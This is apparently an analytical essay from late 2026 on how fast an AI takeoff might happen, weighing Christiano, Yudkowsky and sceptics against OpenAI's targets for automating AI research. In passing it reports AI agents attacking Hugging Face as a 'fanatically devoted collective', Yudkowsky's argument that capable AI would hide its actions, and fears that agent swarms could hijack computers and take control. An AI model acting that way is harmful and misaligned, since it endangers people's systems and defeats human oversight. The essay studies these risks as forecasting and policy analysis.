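The person who made the clock argument also offered to bet at 2:1 against Christiano's prediction that world output will double over four years before it doubles over one. This most naturally means risking two dollars to win one, which makes sense only for someone at least two-thirds sure that the prediction is wrong. Christiano had given his prediction a probability of about 70% in 2021, so he should have been glad to take the other side, with an expected gain of $1.10 for every dollar he risked (0.7 × $2 − 0.3 × $1).

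The writer reasoned that developers were scaling up AI systems much faster than those systems were producing economic value, and that automated AI research would widen the gap. AI would then become extremely powerful before it did much to transform the economy. Christiano, by contrast, had expected AI to take over AI research at around the time it took over other work, so both would speed up together.

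Here OpenAI's targets favour the fast-takeoff side a little, because the company has put automating AI research ahead of other work. Suppose it meets its March 2028 target and superintelligence follows a year later. A four-year doubling of world output would have had to begin by March 2025 to finish in time. Output has grown at about 3% a year since then, so it would have to grow by about 33% a year from the start of 2027. Almost nobody expects that, so the bet against Christiano would very probably win.

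If the automated researcher arrived on time but superintelligence took longer, Christiano could still be right. World output might start growing by 19% a year in 2029 and finish doubling in 2033, before it had ever doubled within a single year. The bet therefore requires a short takeoff as well as the right order of events, and OpenAI's schedule ends when the takeoff begins.

Christiano has since moved somewhat toward the other side of the bet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, unless developers slow down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. By Christiano's own test, this would count as a slow takeoff only if world output grew by more than 80% in that year. If he still gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance in the other two-thirds of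 cases, his total probability of a fast takeoff would be about 53%. He would then be slightly more likely than not to lose the bet, though he should still accept it at 2:1 odds.

That is a striking shift for the leading defender of continuous takeoff. However, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, also says that apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is very close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016. Christiano always expected runaway growth eventually, but he now doubts that the economy will have time to change first.

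Such a bet could be hard to collect on. The person who offered it pointed out that they would win in the same outcomes in which a catastrophe is most likely, after which money would be useless. Still, they specified a result that would prove them wrong, which most people who claim vindication don't do.

### Weeks, hours and a single machine

The clock argument and the bet both support a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's in 2008, when he expected a jump to take weeks or hours. People who now say they believe in a fast or sharp takeoff usually mean one that takes months. One wrote that self-improvement would count as sharp "for most intents and purposes" if it took months rather than years. Patel's prediction concerns a year of compressed progress, and Kokotajlo's median estimate from early 2026 was also about a year, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence.

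A year is 52 times as long as a week and almost 9,000 times as long as an hour. This difference matters because within a year a government could pass a law and a rival company could train a new model. Fast-takeoff thinkers can correctly reply that nobody has disproved the shorter times, since the decisive period has yet to begin, but hardly anyone who has made forecasts since the companies set their targets defends those times. If OpenAI's automated researcher led to superintelligence in twelve months, the takeoff would be much faster than most economists expect but much slower than Yudkowsky described.

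The older picture also centred on one system that could rewrite its own code in ways people could not. Its improvements would look nothing like ordinary research, so other projects could not copy them. OpenAI instead has many thousands of agents that write code, run experiments and monitor training runs, and many people at the company direct them. Much of what the agents find is ordinary engineering, which rivals can learn or rediscover.

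Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that the feedback matters more than its form. A thousand agents improving the next thousand form a loop, as does one program editing itself. Yudkowsky's own 2021 illustration began with an AI that assisted DeepMind's researchers. This reply defends the idea of self-improvement well, but it works less well for a local jump, in which one project gets far ahead of the rest of the world. Sacks's evidence about clustered models is old, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still automating their research at about the same time.

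A local jump could still happen. A participant in one of the discussions suggested that a developer might use today's expensive methods to discover a new kind of AI that was several orders of magnitude more efficient. The work would look like ordinary research until the discovery, and then only that company would have the new AI.

On Epoch AI's index, a tenfold increase in training compute has added about 15 points, and the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. A discovery that made training 100 times as efficient would therefore add about 30 points, or two years of progress, at once. A company that kept such a discovery secret would be far ahead, but two years of progress would not by itself take AI from a research assistant to something beyond human control. The new system would also have to make further discoveries of the same size, and make them quickly.

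Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI online, doubts that automating today's research would lead to a singularity. He grants that AI may become superhuman at AI research, because the research is easy to check, and that it would then be very good at improving models in the ways people already do. But he argues that the current approach allows unlimited progress only on tasks with checkable results, and that skills learned on those tasks do not carry over well to others. On his view, automated researchers would reach the limits of the current approach sooner but would not change those limits. They would need to find a new approach unless the current one already led to a singularity, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did worst at that kind of research.

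### How anyone could lose this argument

A theory that predicts smooth progress until a decisive moment, and explosive progress afterwards, is hard to test before that moment. Yudkowsky's defenders compare his position to a forecast that people will one day send a probe to the Moon, which someone who understands the physics can make long before anyone knows the launch date or the rocket's design. The comparison is partly fair, but early rocket engineers could use physics to calculate the speed a probe would need, and nobody has an equally reliable figure for the returns to AI research.

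Yudkowsky expects progress in the field to become choppier as it approaches superintelligence, and he described a partial test of this. He repeatedly proposed that Christiano write a long list of what smooth progress should look like, so that he could bet against the whole list without saying which items would fail. They never agreed on a list. Epoch AI's index has risen at a nearly constant rate since 2024 and has not become choppier, though nobody has specified how uneven the curve would have to become to support Yudkowsky's prediction.

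Christiano replied in 2021 that a theory can lose credibility even when its supporters decline to make predictions, because anyone who expects weak AI to have little effect must find a large effect improbable. He allowed that nearly all of this improbability might lie in the growth of AI's impact from $1 trillion to $10 trillion before AGI. If so, little of the test has happened yet. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion a year, and even with a generous allowance for the value their customers gain, most of that growth would still be to come.

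The fast-takeoff view could lose ground before any explosion. If AI's impact passed $10 trillion while people were still doing a substantial part of AI research, Yudkowsky's expectation that incomplete AI would be worth little would be wrong by a wide margin. If automated researchers arrived first, while the economy was still growing by 3% a year, that would count against Christiano's expectation. This argument about which comes first withstands the objections better than the claim of vindication does, because it predates the targets, it could turn out to be false, and OpenAI's schedule bears directly on it.

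## How continuous-takeoff thinkers and sceptics read the targets

Two groups reject the idea that OpenAI's targets vindicate fast-takeoff thinkers. Gradualists expect a large takeoff spread over years. Sceptics doubt that automating AI research would cause a takeoff at all. The time between OpenAI's two dates therefore matters a great deal to gradualists, while a sceptic can accept that OpenAI will meet both dates and still doubt that anything dramatic would follow.

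### The schedule as a ladder

A gradualist can read the schedule as a series of gradual steps, with the automated researcher due eighteen months after the intern. Christiano described roughly this sequence in 2018, when he argued that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. OpenAI also told the public what it was building and when it hoped to finish 29 months before the automated researcher was due, whereas fast takeoff was supposed to give little warning. In the meantime, people can learn from the intern's mistakes and prepare for the researcher.

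No prominent gradualist appears to have made this argument in public. Hanson, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood Research, do not appear to have commented on what OpenAI's dates imply about takeoff. Davidson helped write the joint paper of September 2026 but does not appear to have given his own view of the dates. Christiano has said a lot about takeoff since OpenAI announced its dates, and he now forecasts much less time between the rungs than he used to.

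Eighteen months is also short by Christiano's economic test. Even if world output were growing fast enough to double in four years, it would rise by only about 30% in that time, and at its present growth rate it will rise by less than 5%. A gradualist who cites the schedule as support must either expect years of rapid growth after March 2028 or give up the economic test and rely on the order in which AI gains its abilities.

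So far, AI has gained them in the order Christiano expected. On 30 November 2026, twelve weeks after OpenAI announced its intern, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* quotes him as adding that they could become "capable of it in the near future".

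### What people did with the warning

A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one only if people use the extra time. In July 2026, nine months after OpenAI announced its dates, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki, Amodei and Clark, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace.

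thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* pointed out that the signatories wanted governments to prepare ways to coordinate in the future. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people with very different views could sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, the analogy Yudkowsky had used in 2021. The signatures show that many people inside the companies took rapid acceleration seriously, but not which camp they belonged to.

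The letter probably responded more to an accident than to a target. Gold (2026) noted in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident a week earlier, and Altman referred to the incident when he said developers might have to control the pace of AI.

Gradualists can still cite the accident as evidence for their view, because AI too weak to do catastrophic damage alarmed people before anyone had built something stronger. Yudkowsky had argued that a sufficiently capable AI would hide what it was doing until it could hide everything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face failed to stay hidden, but his argument was about more capable systems, so this is weak evidence about whether later ones will give a warning.

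In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for developers to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a worldwide agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

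Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models could do enough of these things to be worth studying. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. This is the practical case for a continuous takeoff, in which weaker systems reveal the problems of stronger ones while people still have time to work on them.

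An extra year or two would roughly double the interval between OpenAI's targets. Developers' actual delays have been much shorter. In November Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, though Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days.

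The effect of such a wait depends on the generation time. The table shows how many rounds of self-improvement would fit into a year if a developer added a wait to each one.

| Length of a round | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

As long as a new model takes months to develop, a 14-day wait hardly matters. It would matter much more if rounds became very short. A company that kept to the wait could not have a takeoff that needed several new models within hours. The table also overstates the effect, because people and older models would go on working during the wait.

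Other developers and governments have not agreed on a slower pace. Altman backed the proposal in Amodei's September essay and promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. But Devor notes in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that, the day before the essay appeared, Bloomberg had reported that Altman was worried competitors would not want to coordinate. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The US and China have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help in an emergency but doesn't limit research.

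By November, Amodei was asking for laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but still thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) said his plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control and said he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to impose one.

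Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, who also endorsed Amodei's September essay, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new abilities to the public. That should worry gradualists, because if companies withheld new abilities, the public would have less experience of the intermediate systems and the economy would have less time to adjust. A takeoff that was gradual inside the laboratories could then look sudden to everyone else. Anthropic had already paused the general release of new frontier models by the end of November.

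These responses partly support the gradualist view. The warning came early enough for people to write letters, let evaluators in and delay a training run, none of which would have been possible in a takeoff lasting hours. But thirteen months after OpenAI announced its dates, nobody had agreed on a shared limit, and the target date for the automated researcher was only sixteen months away.

### What Christiano expects now

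In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto on the risk of AI taking control from people. By then he was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that governs OpenAI, but he spoke only for himself. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that he expected AI to begin automating AI research as it had automated mathematics, and to improve much faster within a year or two as a result.

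His comparison with mathematics is the most specific part of this forecast. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thought the advances AI had helped to produce in October surpassed those of the previous decade, and that he asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. Taken literally, a decade of progress in a month is a 120-fold speed-up. But machine-learning research, unlike checking a proof, can require experiments on thousands of chips. If experiments originally took a tenth of research time and ran no faster, while AI sped up everything else 120-fold, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of about nine times. If experiments had taken half the time, research would go only about twice as fast.

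Christiano acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by compute. He added that it receives far more attention and money. He thought AI progress must slow eventually, but he saw no evidence that it would within four years and thought another ten years of progress reasonably likely.

Because Christiano now expects there to be little time, he thinks developers should probably slow down immediately, so that they have the security and oversight to stop later, when it matters most. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50%. He never predicted that people would be safe in a continuous takeoff, and someone who cites his old essay as a reason to relax is ignoring what he says today.

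His present forecast also fits poorly with the economic half of his 2018 forecast, which was that AI's earnings would rise along with its abilities. Part of his podcast with Patel, which Mowshowitz summarises, was about why revenue growth was slowing even though METR had found that AI progress had nearly doubled in speed. Revenue may lag because companies take time to release and sell their newest models. But the longer it lags, the less likely AI is to transform the economy before superintelligence arrives.

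### Friction in the research loop

Sceptics doubt that the last step of the same schedule would lead to anything unusual. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, made one of the most detailed cases for this view in *Lossy self-improvement* in March 2026. He accepted that AI models were becoming central to their own development and expected at least a year of rapid progress. But he thought an intelligence explosion required a closed loop in which each model improves the next by more than it was itself improved, without growing losses. He expected losses in every cycle, and progress that would look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

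The first loss Lambert described arises because agents can automate only narrow work. An agent can run experiments all night to lower a model's error on a fixed test, but a lower error does not always make the model more useful. He thought the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together, which requires improving many measures at once. He estimated that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially when developers must avoid making the model worse at everything else. He had also seen earlier excitement about automated research. During his PhD, which he began in 2017, many people expected a field called AutoML to design models automatically, but it never changed his job.

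Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher who goes from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents gains a lot. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but Lambert thought few could come up with 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model tend to suggest similar solutions, so the thousandth copy adds less than the tenth.

His last source of friction is institutional. Agents have mostly found improvements through experiments that cost less than $1 million a day. Lambert didn't expect companies to hand agents billions of dollars' worth of computing power to use as they liked, so people would keep arguing over which projects should get the chips.

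The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against Lambert's doubts about large numbers of agents. Amodei described the agents involved as a "fanatically devoted collective", some of which sacrificed themselves for the group's success. A large group of agents can evidently pursue one goal without a person writing a task for each. But they were trying to break into computer systems, where an attempt either works or fails. Choosing a promising research direction gives no such clear signal, so the incident is weaker evidence against Lambert's point about narrow work.

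Whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Epoch AI's index has followed a nearly straight line since 2024, but each year's rise is roughly what a tenfold increase in training compute would produce, so the same line represents exponential growth in the compute developers would otherwise need. Lambert could be right that the chart will stay straight while the abilities it measures grow enormously.

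METR's finding about Anthropic's faster progress is harder to reconcile with linear progress. But Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step. In his view, AI progress consists of S-shaped curves, which rise steeply and then flatten, and the start of each one feels like an exponential, so one fast year is weak evidence about the next. This explanation is reasonable for now, but would become less convincing if progress were still speeding up at the end of 2027.

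### Skills that need practice

Tom Reed's objection would apply even if the research loop had no friction. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argued that an automated laboratory could become superhuman at coding and AI research without becoming superhuman at much else. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A laboratory cut off from the world would improve its AI's scores on its own tests and mistake those scores for general ability.

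Reed starts from the claim that AI becomes good at what it can practise. Coding is unusually easy to practise because the internet holds vast amounts of actual code, whereas for most other work it holds only descriptions and advice. For instance, nobody has published a step-by-step record of thousands of company negotiations, and a model that can write convincingly about the board game Dominion may still play it badly. Better learning methods help a model learn more from each example, but they don't help when there are no examples.

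He also doubts that a laboratory could generate the missing data by simulation, because its AI would already have to understand what success looks like to simulate a skill accurately. Even in coding, he notes, the people who maintain real software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular test. Business is even harder to simulate, since customers reveal what they want only when someone offers them something. Reed borrows this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets produce information that no planner could collect in advance.

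For example, an AI company could open a thousand restaurants at once and learn a great deal, but if it takes a year to see whether a restaurant succeeds, the company cannot start its second round of improvements until the second year. Faster thinking would not shorten that year. In terms of the growth models, Reed is arguing that most skills outside computing have a long generation time, no matter how short it becomes for AI software.

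Reed himself raises the most natural reply, which is that an automated laboratory might invent an AI that learns from experience so quickly that it could master new work soon after leaving the data centre. He doubts that the laboratory could tell a good learning method from a bad one without varied real problems to test it on. Christiano seems more confident, as one section of his podcast with Patel is headed "Superintelligence will be good at learning from real-world experience". Nobody has shown how much variety such a method would need. People learn many jobs that did not exist when human brains evolved, which suggests that the practice problems need not closely resemble the eventual work.

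Another reply is that AI could be extremely dangerous with only the skills Reed grants it. In September Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers. Hacking, like coding, happens entirely on computers, and an AI can practise it in a laboratory. An AI would not need to be able to run a restaurant or a large company before it could do this.

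Reed's laboratory is also more isolated than any real one. OpenAI and Anthropic have many paying customers, and they may learn from some of that use while their agents help with research. If Reed is right that superintelligence depends on learning from real use, AI will have to spread through the economy before it becomes superhuman. He expects the world to look radically different within fifty years, and the path he describes is close to Christiano's original picture, in which weaker systems change the world before the strongest arrive. He therefore thinks policymakers may be focusing too much on what AI does inside laboratories and too little on who holds valuable data about real work.

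### Ball's range of outcomes

Dean Ball took OpenAI's schedule more literally than most sceptics do. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, he wrote that people should stop debating whether companies would automate AI research and ask how. He cited both of OpenAI's dates but expected hundreds of thousands of automated interns, whereas Altman had spoken of an intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

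Ball left open whether automated research would produce faster progress of a familiar kind or change what AI is. He compared AI progress to a sports car that passes a bystander at 200 miles an hour. If a second car passed at 300, the difference would be enormous to the driver but the bystander might barely notice it, whereas everyone would notice if the second car had taught itself to fly.

To show how wide the range is, Ball imagined a laboratory with 1,000 research staff, of whom about 800 look for small improvements to existing methods and 200 look for new methods. He thought automation would help the 800 most directly. He started from Amodei's estimate that such work makes AI development about four times as efficient each year, and considered how that figure might change. The table gives the results over the eighteen months between OpenAI's two dates.

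| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over eighteen months | Time the same gain would take at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (no change) | 8 times | 1.5 years |
| 4.8 times | 11 times | 1.7 years |
| 8 times | 23 times | 2.3 years |
| 40 times | 253 times | 4 years |

Ball considered the last row unlikely. Even a 40-fold gain in a year would be only about 2.7 times the old pace of 4-fold a year, because efficiency gains multiply from one year to the next. If automation made the same improvements arrive ten times as fast, efficiency would grow about a million-fold in a year (4^10). A fast takeoff would need growth much closer to that than to any row in the table.

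METR's later estimate for Anthropic is only roughly comparable with these figures, because its index also reflects growth in compute. It puts the index's rise at 1.9 times its old pace, compared with 1.5 times in Ball's eightfold case, even though Anthropic had not yet fully automated its research. Ball's lower cases may therefore have been too cautious.

Ball concluded that automated research deserved a targeted policy response whatever the outcome, and he asked policymakers to avoid hysteria. He especially wanted them to see more of what was happening, because most of the change would happen out of public view. Gradualists and fast-takeoff thinkers could both accept this conclusion, since it doesn't depend on the speed of takeoff.

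Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also allowed that he could be wrong. The essay argues that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. In a July talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said this was the right way to think about AI unless there was a discontinuity, and he named recursive self-improvement as a possible one. He added that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. This could be true even if AI research accelerated sharply, since firms and governments would still need time to adopt the results.

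Other academics have been more dismissive. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology described the companies as boarding a "hype train", according to Scientific American. The companies' commercial interest in the idea is a reason to check their measurements, but it doesn't show that AI research won't accelerate.

### Limits that developers could remove

Fast-takeoff thinkers reply to all these sceptics that partial automation is weak evidence about full automation. Lambert wrote about agents that wait for a person to give them tasks. If an AI could choose the tasks itself, a shortage of human ideas would no longer limit how many agents a laboratory could use. But the agents would still need chips, and copies of the same model might still have the same ideas, so some of the friction Lambert described would remain.

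This argument is strongest against the friction from people controlling the budget. Lambert thought this friction would never disappear, and OpenAI now says that people will supervise its 2028 system. But companies choose to keep people in charge, and competition gives them a reason to change that. If letting AI allocate the chips made research twice as fast, a company that kept people in charge would fall behind one that did not. Anthropic has already settled on a much shorter wait between models than its chief executive recommends.
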